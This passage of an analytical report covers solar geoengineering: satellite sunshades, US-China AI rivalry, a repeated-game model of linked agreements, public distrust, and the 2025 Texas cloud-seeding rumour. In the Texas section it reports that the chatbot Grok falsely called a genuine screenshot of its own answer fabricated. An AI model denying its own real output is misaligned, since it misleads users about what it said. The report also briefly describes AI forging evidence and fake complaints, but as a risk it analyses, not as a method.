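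Blocking even 1% of the Earth's sunlight would take about 1.3 million square kilometres of reflectors, roughly the area of Peru, because the Earth presents a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres to the Sun. Lee (2025) notes in *Musk proposes “blocking sunlight with satellites to stop global warming* that SpaceX had launched about 10,000 satellites by late 2025, more than any other organisation. In a fleet of that size, each satellite would need a reflector of 130 square kilometres, or a square more than 11 km across. In low orbit the fleet would have to be at least twice as large, because a satellite there spends at most half its time between the Earth and the Sun.

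Weight is an even bigger obstacle. A film weighing 10 grams per square metre, about a quarter as much as kitchen foil, would still weigh 13 million tonnes in total. A rocket that lifted 100 tonnes at a time would need 130,000 launches, or ten a day for more than 35 years, which explains why Musk wants to use material from the Moon. *The UK is funding research on a planetary sunshade of 5,000 spacecraft* (Villellas, 2026) describes a similar plan to block 1% of sunlight, which its backers think is 20 to 40 years away. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Wants to Block Out the Sun*, cost estimates are several trillion dollars, and Musk has not announced any plan for SpaceX to build the satellites. SAI would be far cheaper, so it is much more likely to be the method used for at least the next two decades.

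If the satellites did work, one firm would own the rockets that maintain them, the AI that steers them and the shade itself. Bankruptcy, sanctions or a serious software fault could then disrupt all three at once. Governments could not easily hire a replacement if nobody else had enough rockets. They would also have much less time to respond than with SAI, because a faulty command could turn the reflectors edge-on within minutes and let all the sunlight back in.

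The firm would also gain bargaining power in unrelated disputes. A regulator might hesitate to restrict its AI models if the firm could respond by neglecting the shade. But the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space, so the United States would share responsibility for a SpaceX sunshade. Other countries might find US supervision no more reassuring than control by the firm alone.

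One advantage of a single operator is that rival programmes could not work against each other. A shade between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million km from Earth, would cast a blurred shadow across the whole planet, so nobody could use it to darken one country. In low orbit, however, the operator could choose which places to shade. When someone on X asked how the system would treat regions fairly and handle conflicts over control, Musk answered "Yes" and repeated that the adjustments would be tiny.

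### Coalitions and the funding gap

Low (2026), in *The changing shape of climate technofixes*, sees these cases as part of a wider trend. Governments have no adequate plan for cutting emissions deeply and keeping temperatures livable, and Low argues that speculative technologies are filling the gap. Most still involve managing carbon, but SRM, AI and the space industry now come with larger promises. Low argues that many of the people promoting these technologies are also making the climate crisis worse, and that their coalitions could entrench the carbon economy while claiming to offer a way out. Low wants precautionary rules that cover several technologies at once.

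Musk's proposal fits this argument very closely, since it joins all three fields and plays down what clean energy can achieve. So does the informal network of space companies that the Planetary Sunshade Foundation, a non-profit, has set up to work on a giant shade. But members of a coalition would lobby together, fund one another or support the same rules as well as sharing a vision, and there is little sign of AI and SRM companies doing this. Andrew Nutter, who runs one of the space companies in the network, told Hiar that his company's business does not depend on a sunshade. Kim Zou, who heads a market intelligence firm, said most climate and energy investors still saw nothing in SRM to invest in. Low describes the dynamics as still emerging, and the evidence for them is also at an early stage.

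Supporters of private funding reply that somebody has to pay for the work. Live in the Future, citing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, puts worldwide funding for SRM research at only about $8 million in 2018. Iseman told Noema that entrepreneurs are well placed to solve a crisis where universities and governments have failed. The Trump administration has also cut funding for climate research, including for an annual report on Arctic warming.

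The funding gap remains, but it has narrowed, and public money has started to fill it. ARIA's British programme is worth £56.8 million, about as much as Stardust has raised. ARIA takes no stake in the companies it funds and requires them to publish their results, even if these show that a method is unsafe or doesn't work. A venture capital fund has little reason to pay for such results. The shortage of money is therefore a better reason to fund more programmes like ARIA's than to leave the work to investors who profit only if someone starts cooling the planet.

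## Does rivalry over AI make climate conflict likelier?

Hostility between great powers plausibly increases the danger from both AI and SRM, and AI may itself add to that hostility. The United States and China each fear that the other will gain a lasting lead from AI, and a government that fears its rival in one field may trust it less in others. Through this one-way effect, AI would raise the risk of conflict over the climate. The two countries would quarrel over trade and Taiwan even without AI, so the added risk depends on how much AI increases their existing hostility.

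### The free-driver problem

Cutting emissions is expensive and everyone shares the benefit, so each country would rather leave the work to others. Economists call this free riding. SRM creates the opposite problem, because one large country could pay for it alone and every other country would get the effects whether it wanted them or not. The country that wants the most cooling can therefore impose it on the rest, which economists call the free-driver problem.

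Suppose country A wants 0.5°C of cooling, B wants 1.0°C and C wants 1.5°C. C might be hot and short of water, while A might be cold enough for its farmers to gain from some warming. Whatever A and B inject, C injects enough to bring the total cooling to 1.5°C, so everyone gets that much.

Suppose that each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets. At 1.5°C of cooling, A loses 1 unit, B loses 0.25 and C loses nothing, a total of 1.25. At 1.0°C, A and C each lose 0.25 and B loses nothing, a total of 0.5. The compromise is better for the group, but C has no reason to accept it unless the others can offer it something or threaten it.

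### Countermeasures

A and B could threaten trade sanctions, sabotage or an attack on C's airfields. CEPA, a transatlantic security think tank, notes that neighbours whose harvests have failed might see a unilateral programme as a hostile act, and that defence specialists now discuss wars in which states sabotage one another's interventions.

A could also try counter-geoengineering, for example by releasing gases that warm the planet. If A undid 1.0°C of the cooling, C could raise its injections until they offset 2.5°C, and A could respond again. Even if the two sides cancelled out each other's effect on temperature, the world would get less rain, because SRM reduces rainfall more per degree of cooling than the gases increase it per degree of warming.

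The threat alone might persuade C to compromise, but only if C believed it. Such a threat failed during the Cold War. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) describes Project West Ford, a US Air Force plan to put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect military radio signals. The first launch, in 1961, failed to release the needles. In July 1962, the Soviet Union said it would destroy any second belt by orbiting needles in the opposite direction. The United States evidently didn't believe this and launched again in May 1963. The experiment worked, and the Soviet Union sent a letter of complaint to the United Nations.

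The Soviet Union could safely back down because the needles would disperse within a few years. An SAI programme might run for decades, so its opponents would have more reason to carry out a threat and more time to do it.

### Who could deploy SAI?

The free-driver example assumes that any country could cool the planet and that nobody could stop it. Horton and colleagues question both assumptions for one demanding case, a programme that cools the Earth by 1°C by 2050. It would inject between one and ten million tonnes of sulfur a year and need up to several hundred specialised aircraft that do not yet exist. Only a few companies could build the airframes or engines, and they depend so heavily on their governments that they would be very unlikely to build them without official support. That leaves about ten capable states: the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Japan, Canada, France,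 Germany and the United Kingdom.

Money is less of an obstacle. Horton and colleagues think the largest companies and richest individuals could potentially afford the tens of billions of dollars needed each year. *Reframing the Conversation on Climate Intervention and Security* (Sikorsky and Talati, 2026) cites estimates of $10–15 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided. But a billionaire would still need an aerospace company to build the fleet and government permission to fly it. This fits the finding from Harvard's Salata Institute that rogue players are unlikely to take control.

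Other states could also stop most of the ten from going ahead. Horton and colleagues imagine India proceeding against the wishes of both the United States and China. China could cut off the ingredients that India's drug industry depends on, and either power could attack India's digital infrastructure. Horton and colleagues conclude, as does Nielsen (2025), that only the United States and China could sustain a programme against determined opposition. A programme would probably happen if both wanted it and probably would not if both opposed it. If they disagreed, the outcome would be unpredictable.

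Horton and colleagues support this with three Cold War cases, one for each combination. Both superpowers wanted research in Antarctica, and other countries set aside their territorial claims so that it could continue. Both wanted to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the tests eventually stopped. They disagreed about West Ford, a US project to put copper needles in orbit for radio communication, and the dispute faded only when communications satellites made the needles obsolete.

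Three cases chosen to illustrate a theory are a weak test of it, and the nuclear case offers only limited reassurance. The superpowers signed their test ban in 1963, but France did not announce a move to underground tests until 1974, and China did not make the change until 1980. American technical help made the French move possible and probably helped China too. Two much weaker states therefore defied the superpowers for 11 and 17 years, and stopped partly because they had help with an alternative. Seventeen years would be ample time for an SAI programme to change the climate and create a risk of termination shock.

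The finding also applies only to a large, fast programme that one state runs without help. SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* notes that modified aircraft could carry out a smaller programme at lower altitude near the poles. Sikorsky and Talati think many countries, or groups of them, could deploy SRM. Their view is compatible with the finding, since a group might manage a programme that none of its members could run alone.

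A secret programme is less likely. Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) surveyed the possible sizes of SAI programmes and concluded that civilian observers in other countries could detect one well before it was large enough to harm those countries.

If Horton and colleagues are right, the two countries whose agreement matters most for SAI are also the two that lead in AI. A quarrel over AI would therefore strain the relationship they need to prevent a conflict over SAI.

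### Distrust

Horton and colleagues doubt that the United States and China would fight over SAI alone. They worry more that it could add to the countries' other grievances. Government orders for special aircraft could widen a trade war, better high-altitude engines could become part of the technology race, and new airbases in remote places could look like preparations for war.

In *A Dose of Realism*, Sikorsky explains the danger with the political scientist Robert Jervis's spiral model. Each side takes a defensive step, the other mistakes it for aggression and responds, and both drift into a conflict that neither wanted. Rivalry over AI could make the two sides more suspicious of each other from the start.

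How strongly officials suspect a rival of causing a drought depends on how much they suspected it beforehand. Suppose that a country has a 20% chance of drought in any year, and its officials believe that a rival's interference would raise this to 40%. An official who thought there was a 5% chance of interference before a drought should put it at about 10% afterwards. An official who began at 20%, after years of hostility over AI, should put it at 33%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same drought, but the second might well want to retaliate.

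Such suspicions already exist without SRM. In 2024, India's defence minister said the ministry would ask friendly countries to help rule out an enemy's involvement in natural disasters near the Chinese border. CEPA reports that Iranian leaders have accused Israel and others of stealing Iran's rain. Neither case had much to do with AI, so governments can blame a rival for the weather even without an AI race.

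Distrust also makes it harder to prove innocence. Sikorsky notes that states often use civilian organisations and research to hide their activity. China might therefore doubt that an American SRM company was really private, especially if its investors had ties to the defence sector, as Stardust's first backer does. A government that suspects the other side's AI laboratories of hiding state activity would readily suspect its SRM companies too.

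### Securitisation

Securitisation means treating a matter as a threat to national security, which moves it out of ordinary politics. Officials may then keep research secret, give the armed forces a larger role, or act before the public has a say. *How SRM Intersects with Geopolitics and Security* reports political scientist Danielle Young's warning that governments could use a climate emergency to justify SAI "without adequate consideration of the potential consequences".

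People in Washington have begun to describe SRM in these terms. Banks (2026), in *The National Security Case for U.S. Leadership in SRM Technology*, calls SRM a "double-edged sword" and argues that the United States should lead its development. A month later, SilverLining and the Rainey Center's *Protecting American Weather Sovereignty* (2026) presents the atmosphere as the country's next strategic domain. Allen's *Geoengineering and Security in the Indo-Pacific*, published in a US Air Force journal, treats geoengineering as both a possible strategic tool and a security problem. Kelkar (2026), in *Weather sovereignty*, writes that the Chinese government is also beginning to treat changes to the atmosphere as a matter of national security. Kelkar expects the Global South to suffer from the competition.

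Banks draws the clearest documented link between AI rivalry and SRM. According to Sikorsky and Talati, Banks warns that China could turn its atmospheric research into a weapon by combining its weather modification programme with advances in AI and a policy of sharing civilian research with the army. China has run that programme for decades, but fear about AI makes it look more threatening.

Sikorsky and Talati find very little evidence for the threat. China has the world's largest weather modification programme, with tens of thousands of workers and hundreds of thousands of cloud-seeding operations over two decades. But the effects of cloud seeding are local and brief, and the programme's size is not evidence that China wants to damage American harvests or could do so. China has good reasons to want more rain at home, since its northern farmland is dry and its monsoon is increasingly erratic.

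Sikorsky and Talati also fear that the warning could be self-fulfilling. If American officials treat all atmospheric research as a contest, Chinese officials may conclude that they are in one, and both may start to hide their work. Sikorsky and Talati say that nuclear, cyber, space and biological technologies all show this pattern, but they do not go through the cases, so their claim about escalation also rests more on assertion than on evidence.

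Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, take almost the opposite approach, arguing that researchers should start from rivalry because most simulations assume countries will cooperate for at least a century. They point to a 2023 US military doctrine that lists technology and the physical environment among the instruments of national power. In congressional hearings on SRM, members have often asked whether rivals were researching it rather than whether it would help the climate.

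Möller and Young also dispute the common view that SRM cannot be a weapon because nobody can aim it. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are hard to contain too, and states have still built them. A government can also coerce others by threatening to use a technology or to withhold it. For example, an operator could threaten to stop an SRM programme that its neighbours had come to rely on, although the rapid warming that followed would harm the operator too.

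The two pairs of researchers disagree less than they seem to. Sikorsky and Talati deny that a state could secretly wreck one country's harvest, and the physics supports them on that. Möller and Young describe blackmail, which does not require precision. But they overstate their case when they say that states are "as likely" to use SRM for other strategic ends as for the climate. Their evidence shows that such uses are possible and that officials think about them, but it is not enough to estimate a probability.

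It is harder to say whether studying these uses helps. Möller and Young admit that a fast climate emulator could help a hostile government plan an SAI programme as well as help others prepare for one. They still want open research on the worst cases, because governments would otherwise do it in secret. Openness seems right for political scenarios, since an attacker could work out most of what they contain for itself, but less clearly right for detailed injection plans.

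Securitisation could even reduce the risk of wrongly blaming a country for climate intervention. Sikorsky and Talati support most of what the two American reports recommend, including better monitoring of the stratosphere and better ways to identify who is responsible for a change. If Congress funds this work out of fear of China, the data could show that China has not intervened. The benefit would depend on whether other governments could see the data and trusted them.

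### A shift in relative power

Horton and colleagues assume that the United States and China will remain the only superpowers until at least 2050. AI could change that before then. If either country gained a decisive lead, it could cool the planet over the other's objections or prevent the other from doing so. A deadlock between equals would then be less likely, but nobody could restrain the leader if it became a free driver.

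Governments' expectations of a shift in power could matter before any shift happens. Suppose two governments each think they have a 70% chance of winning the AI race and want a 70% say over SRM. Their demands add up to 140%, so they cannot agree. If they knew their true chances, a fifty-fifty split might suit both. Each would rather wait until it had a stronger bargaining position. The delay would not cause conflict immediately, but it would leave SRM without agreed rules for longer.

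A government that expects to lose has the opposite incentive, to act while it still can. It might start an SAI programme early and hope that the risk of termination shock would force its stronger rival to continue the programme. This is less plausible than delay, because developing the aircraft would take many years and the rival would notice. The rival could also take over the programme and choose its own target temperature.

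AI might also make countermeasures easier. Horton and colleagues count cyberattacks among the ways to stop a weaker state, and AI agents that find flaws in software could help carry them out. The ability to ground an SAI fleet without killing anyone could deter a reckless operator, but it could also tempt a government to sabotage a programme it would never have bombed.

### Issue linkage

Issue linkage means making cooperation on one issue depend on cooperation on another. The United States might, for example, share data on the stratosphere only as long as China kept to an agreement on AI. The basic theory comes from economics. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (1990), Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston studied firms that compete in several markets and can respond to a rival's price cut in one market by cutting prices in all of them. Governments that deal with each other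 on several issues are in a similar position.

In a repeated game, two governments choose in each round whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of c. A government that cheats gets a larger payoff, d, in that round, but the other then stops cooperating for good, and each gets a smaller payoff, p, in every later round. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a government values the next round compared with this one. At δ = 0.6, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 6 today.

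Cooperating forever is worth c/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth d now plus δp/(1 − δ) later. Cooperation therefore holds if

δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p).

The numerator is what a government gains by cheating once, and the denominator is how much its payoff falls when punishment begins. In the table below, p is zero, so the total value of cheating is the payoff from cheating once.

| Agreement | Cooperating, per round (c) | Cheating once (d) | Lowest δ that works | Value of cooperating at δ = 0.6 | Value of cooperating at δ = 0.5 |
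|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easier issue alone | 3 | 4 | 0.25 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Harder issue alone | 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Both issues, linked | 6 | 13 | 0.54 | 15 | 12 |

At 0.6, the harder agreement fails on its own, because cheating is worth 9 and cooperating only 7.5. If the governments link the two agreements, a government that cheats on one loses both, so its best way to cheat is to break both at once, which is worth 13. Cooperating on both is worth 15, so the linked agreement holds. On the easier issue, cooperating is worth 3.5 more than cheating, which more than covers the shortfall of 1.5 on the harder one.

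At 0.5, the easier issue has only 2 units to spare and the harder one is 3 short. Cheating on both is worth 13 and cooperating is worth 12, so the linked agreement collapses. The governments lose cooperation on the harder issue, which they could not have saved anyway, and also on the easier one, where it would have held easily without the link.

An agreement on AI would probably be harder to sustain than one on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). A country that secretly broke an AI agreement might gain a lasting military or economic lead before anybody noticed, whereas a country that broke an SAI agreement would need a visible fleet of aircraft and would wait years for much of the benefit. If so, linking the two agreements would use the relative stability of the SAI agreement to support the AI one, and people who care mainly about the climate should be wary of the trade.

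Rivalry over AI could also lower the discount factor. Suppose a government gives the next round a weight of 0.75 if the relationship lasts, and expects a one in five chance that it will break down before then. The discount factor is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. If the AI race raises the chance of a breakdown to one in three, the factor falls to 0.5. Linking the two agreements would then destroy both, whereas at 0.6 it would save the harder one.

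Governments could avoid this loss by being willing to keep one agreement without the other. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, firms that meet in two markets can always treat them separately, so contact in a second market never makes them worse at cooperating. The loss at 0.5 occurs only because the governments have linked the agreements and refuse to separate them when the link no longer works. In practice, a president who has publicly called two agreements a package may find it hard to keep only one of them.

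The simple model leaves out mistakes, which make linkage riskier. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each round that one government wrongly concludes that the other has cheated on AI. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one such mistake is 40%. The mistake ends the AI agreement and, if the issues are linked, cooperation on SRM too, even though neither government has cheated.

The stakes rise again once a joint SRM programme is running, because ending cooperation might also end the programme and cause rapid warming. If that warming lowers the punishment payoff on SRM from 0 to −6, the lowest discount factor that sustains the linked agreement falls from 0.54 to 7/19, or about 0.37. A harsher punishment makes deliberate cheating less attractive, but it also makes a mistaken accusation far more harmful. The threat is also less believable, because the government that carried it out would suffer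 the same warming.

Edward Parson made a more hopeful case for linkage in *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance* (2014), but he was linking two closely related issues, SRM and emission cuts. He set out four ways to link them and argued that SRM could strengthen the incentive to cut emissions, contrary to the usual fear that it would deter emission cuts. Governments could, for instance, give a say over SRM only to countries that cut emissions. The two issues are related because lower emissions reduce how much SRM anyone would want. A limit on AI training wouldn't help governments decide how much cooling to choose, so linking AI to SRM would be purely a bargaining device.

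### How the rivals have behaved

The best real example of this kind of damage came from a dispute over Taiwan, not AI or SRM. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to resume the talks in November, after their presidents met. A dispute over a much harder issue thus stopped cooperation on an easier one for about three months. Mehling's *In the Vortex of Great Power Competition* (2025) argues that climate policy is colliding with strategic rivalry more broadly, especially where climate policy meets trade. If disputes over Taiwan and trade can disrupt climate cooperation, rivalry over AI presumably can too.

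The two governments are still talking about AI itself, though. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. As Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said that both countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, a principle that matters most for nuclear weapons. Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this principle.

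These commitments are weak, but they count against the idea that an AI race must damage relations on every other issue. The reported agreements covered only AI, and neither side seems to have linked them to the climate. Keeping the two separate is probably better while the AI agreements are so vague, because a government cannot easily tell whether its rival has broken an unwritten promise.

There is even less evidence about what states want from SRM. The six articles in Lazard's collection infer the positions of governments and industries from public information, and the introduction describes their interests and strategies as unformed but changing fast. SRM360 adds that even countries powerful enough to act alone would face constraints that make doing so less attractive. Rivalry over AI probably makes climate conflict somewhat more likely, mainly by adding to distrust between the United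 States and China. But no government currently has an SAI programme to fight over, and the rivalry is more likely to damage shared research and the chance of agreeing on rules early.

The same channels could also make conflict less likely. Möller and Young suggest a hotline for SRM, like the one between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, so that leaders could ask about a suspicious flight or an unexplained haze before reacting. The channel for AI incidents would be a natural starting point, since officials on both sides will already have decided who answers it and what counts as an incident. But that channel would leave out India, Russia and the other states able to build a fleet, as well as the countries whose rainfall is most at risk.

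## How does each technology affect public trust in the other?

People living under an unexplained haze would have to decide whether to believe what officials and scientists told them about it, and AI could make that harder. They might reject an SRM programme because they distrust the AI that helps to run it, or because someone has used AI to forge evidence against it. A disputed programme that AI helps to run could in turn make people more suspicious of AI elsewhere in government.

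### Decisions that nobody can inspect

Machen and Pearce (2025) argue in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* that AI could weaken democratic control of climate policy even when it makes policy more efficient. For example, it could narrow the options before anyone debates them. An algorithm that searches for the best policy needs numerical goals, so it tends to leave out things that are hard to measure, such as farmers' inherited knowledge of their land. Its designers also have to decide how much each goal matters.

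Suppose plan A cools the Earth by 0.5°C and cuts a region's rainfall by 1%, plan B cools it by 1.0°C and cuts rainfall by 2%, and plan C cools it by 0.5°C and cuts rainfall by 2%. An algorithm can reject plan C because plan A cools the Earth just as much and cuts rainfall less. But it cannot choose between A and B until somebody decides how much lost rainfall an extra half degree of cooling is worth. If the designers build that judgement into the software, the public sees one recommended plan and may never learn that there was a choice.

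AI could also change who takes part. Machen and Pearce have seen modellers and statisticians gain influence over climate policy at the expense of ecologists and atmospheric physicists. They expect AI to extend this shift and to concentrate power in private companies in the United States and China. Anyone can now ask a chatbot about the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but doing so doesn't give them a say in the decision.

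Lastly, Machen and Pearce worry that talk of a "climate emergency" could make people accept weaker accountability as officials gradually come to rely on AI. A government that declares an emergency usually gives extra powers to a known leader for a limited time. Gradual reliance on AI instead spreads responsibility among programmers, data suppliers and the officials themselves, with no end date.

An SRM programme run in this way might lack legitimacy even if it worked. Suppose it cooled the planet as planned and left most regions better off, but one region lost 5% of its rain. Farmers there would want to know who had accepted that loss on their behalf and how they could appeal. Being told that the model had found the best overall result would not answer either question. Automation would leave them with nobody to complain to, although some participants in the Cambridge workshop hoped it would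 make SRM look less political.

Machen and Pearce present an argument, not new data, and their clearest example of a public revolt is not about climate. In August 2020, after the pandemic forced the British government to cancel school exams, officials used a predictive model to set students' A-level grades. Students marched against the algorithm and the government abandoned it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, and England's exam regulator published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, so experts could inspect it. But students objected that it judged them partly by their school's past results, and they had no say in that.

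### Explainable models and open data

The exam case suggests that openness is not enough, but openness would still answer part of the complaint. SRM research is already fairly open. The CIDER emulator, for example, is simple enough to run on a laptop. The program that Petchetti and Visioni trained to recognise SAI strategies gives each input a weight, so a critic can see which regions and measurements led to its answer. Roesch and colleagues want to make neural networks open to similar checks. A government could publish its model, its data and the importance it gave to each goal, then invite critics to run the model.

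Few people can read the code of a conventional climate model, so it would be unfair to compare AI with a perfectly transparent alternative. Machen and Pearce call AI the latest in a series of "black boxes" in climate policy.

However, explaining how a network reached its answer does not justify the goal somebody gave it. Open data also helps only those who can use it, and countries that could not were at a disadvantage in ARIA's crisis simulations. AI might narrow the gap by helping a small environment ministry do its own analysis, if the ministry trusted the AI.

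Machen and Pearce want governments to treat AI as one source of knowledge among many and to let experts and the public challenge the values built into it. A practical way to do this for SAI would be to publish several plans, each based on different priorities, instead of a single optimal plan.

People also have to know that a fair process exists. Thompson (2026), who works for a group that promotes public deliberation on SRM, argues that actual and perceived legitimacy depend on each other: "Impeccable but invisible gets distrust. Inclusive-looking but hollow gets backlash." Thompson's group proposes independent scientific reviews and a public registry of research plans and funding. By Thompson's argument, people would distrust an AI system that balanced every region's interests perfectly but in a way nobody could follow.

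### A decade of ambiguous weather

A successful SAI programme might not win over doubters quickly, because many people would not see it working for years. *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment* (Keys, Barnes and colleagues, 2022) studied ten simulations of the same SAI programme that differed only in natural variation. The programme kept the global average temperature steady, but in the ten years after injections began, between 10% and 55% of the world's people lived in places that warmed faster than 0.1°C per decade.

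In the worst of the ten simulations, 49% of the land warmed, including heavily populated parts of India, South-East Asia, West Africa and the eastern United States. The largest economies were especially likely to have many people in warming areas, so the governments best able to run a programme could face the most doubt at home. Across broad areas of several continents, at least one year in the first decade of SAI was hotter than any in the 20 years before it.

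These results come mainly from one climate model. Keys and colleagues also assume that people would judge the programme by the temperature trend where they live. Earlier research on how people perceive climate change supports this assumption, but they did not survey anyone. News of a steady global average temperature might reassure some people. Still, even Waxman and colleagues, whose company hopes to sell an SAI system, warn that people could think it had failed when it was working as designed.

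Natural events could also look like side effects. Suppose the world has 100 farming regions, each with a 10% chance of a severe drought in any year. Even if SAI had no effect on rainfall, about 65 would have at least one severe drought in the ten years after injections began. People in all 65 could truthfully say that the drought came after the injections started. If SAI did change rainfall, people in some regions would be right to blame it, but for years nobody could reliably tell which regions those were.

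Scientists can detect the effects of climate intervention sooner with data from the whole world. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) estimated that a full-scale programme would have a detectable effect on the global temperature in about a year, but that a regional experiment would not. Similarly, Petchetti and Visioni's program identified the SAI strategy up to 87% of the time with worldwide data, but never more than 60% of the time with a single measurement from a single region. People experience the weather in one place, so they would have to take the global evidence on trust.

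### How forged evidence could fill the gap

Suppose the monsoon fails two years after an SAI programme begins. Someone who wants to stop the programme or win compensation could use AI to fabricate a scientific paper, a "leaked" memo in which officials say the programme's benefits justify the drought, and matching flight logs. AI makes it quick and cheap to produce many such documents, consistent with one another, in every local language.

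Investigators might show within days that the memo was forged. But if a journalist then asked whether SAI had caused the drought, an honest scientist might have to say that nobody could tell yet. The memo would have given people a clear answer that scientists couldn't, and some would go on believing it after they knew the memo was fake.

An operator could also use AI to invent reassuring data, or could dismiss real evidence of harm as an AI fake. The second tactic becomes more believable as fakes become more common, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". The best protection would be independent measurements by several rival countries, since a forger could not alter all of them.

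Nobody is running an SAI programme, so this is conjecture. Rumours about other kinds of weather control give some idea of how much difference AI makes.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, flash floods in central Texas killed more than 120 people. Two days earlier, a start-up called Rainmaker had seeded clouds in the region to produce more rain. DW's *Fact check* (2025) reports that a post on X suggesting a link between the seeding and the floods had over 2.6 million views within four days. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, announced a bill to ban weather modification in a post with over 8.3 million views. Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, also spread the theory.

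The claim was false, and meteorologists quickly rejected it, as The Star's *Misinformation on cloud seeding swirls after deadly Texas floods* (2025) reports. Rainmaker's chief executive, Augustus Doricko, said the crew seeded two clouds in the early afternoon of 2 July and both were gone by four o'clock. Sandra Yuter, an atmospheric scientist, told DW that the wind would have carried the seeded air at least 1,000 km away by the time of the flood. Seeding can increase rain from an existing cloud by perhaps 20% at most and cannot supply the water for a storm of that size.

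The people who spread the rumour mostly used genuine material. EBU Spotlight's *Questions raised over role of cloud seeding in deadly Texas floods* traced a widely shared map of cloud-seeding projects to a Texas state agency's website, and found that a Rainmaker document shared with it was also real. A popular video of "blue rain" at a Texas campsite dated from May, two months before the flood. CAAD's *Texas Floods*, by a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, does not mention AI. It says the rumour seems to have begun with online conspiracy theorists and took off when Greene and Flynn repeated it.

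There were many AI fakes about the flood, but the known examples misled people about what it looked like, not about whether weather control had caused it. *Internet awash with fake AI footage of Texas floods* (Elmas, 2025) found that many videos of the disaster were either AI-generated or showed floods in other countries. An expert consulted by Full Fact concluded that one compilation was AI-generated because all eight scenes had the same camera angle and none of the tiny shakes of a real camera.

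Grok, the chatbot built into X, correctly told users that cloud seeding had not caused the flood. It also blamed budget cuts at the weather service for inadequate warnings. After users complained, it posted that a screenshot of its own answer was fabricated, a small and apparently accidental example of the liar's dividend, in which real evidence is dismissed as fake.

AI-generated content therefore seems to have contributed little to the Texas rumour, and Grok helped somewhat to correct it. Nobody has shown how much X's ranking algorithm, which is also a form of AI, helped the rumour to spread. Similar rumours have followed extreme weather elsewhere. Komar and Dirks (2025) note that people blamed cloud seeding for floods in Dubai and Oman in April 2024, and that October accused the US government of creating Hurricanes Helene and Milton.

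The Texas case is less reassuring about SAI. Scientists could rule out cloud seeding within days because its effects are local and last only hours. An SAI programme would slightly alter the weather everywhere for as long as it ran, so its operator could never rule out that the particles had contributed to a flood. People would instead argue over how much the particles had changed the flood's likelihood or severity, which is much harder to settle quickly in public.

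Good records would help with both technologies. Much of the case for Rainmaker's innocence rested on the company's own account of its flights, and EBU Spotlight could not verify when the company had suspended them. The US government keeps a database of weather modification, but *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) cites an official audit which estimated that 78% of operators' initial reports contained at least one error. A government without reliable records of cloud seeding will struggle to answer accusations about activity in the stratosphere.

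### State bans

Hester and Segall report that legislators in 38 US states have introduced 133 bills since 2023 to ban SRM, weather modification or both. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made some of these activities a felony, with fines of up to $100,000. According to the Florida Senate summary, the state must provide an online form for reporting suspected activity, and public airports must file monthly reports of any aircraft equipped for it. Hester and Segall say the Florida law has produced no documented violations. Florida's attorney general was among those who blamed cloud seeding for the Texas floods.

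AI does not explain this movement. Many of the bills draw on the "chemtrails" theory, which holds that the white trails behind aircraft contain secretly sprayed toxic chemicals. The theory is much older than today's AI, and about 10% of Americans believe it. The Texas floods did not start the movement either. Before the floods, when Florida's bill had passed only one chamber, Legal Planet's *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* had already counted bills in more than 30 states.

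Organised campaigning explains more. Legal Planet found that many bills had such similar wording that they probably came from a common source. More recently, *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) described a group called The GeoFight, which uses lawsuits, donations and social media to influence the debate. Such groups may well use AI to write and spread their material, as many organisations now do, but there is no evidence that their success depends on it.

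Some supporters of the bans have reasonable concerns. Hester and Segall, who oppose the bans, find that many legislators, whatever they think of chemtrails, object to companies or governments altering the weather without anyone's consent. Hester and Segall would address that concern by requiring permits, because a state that bans all experiments cannot set conditions for them or demand their data.

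The campaign has also had limited success. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) counts 70 bills in 29 states this year, only one of which became law. In November, the organisation's *Climate Permitting Works* (2026) reported that Alaska was moving away from a ban and towards close oversight. The organisation favours research and so has an interest in presenting the bans as a failure, but most of the bills did fail.

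AI could still make the existing bans harder to administer. Florida's environmental agency has to investigate public reports that seem to warrant it. One person could use an AI model to send the agency thousands of different, plausible fake reports with photographs, and officials would have to separate them from any real ones.

### Data centres and SRM experiments

Data centres give people who are angry about AI an obvious local target. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which uses CNBC's count, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

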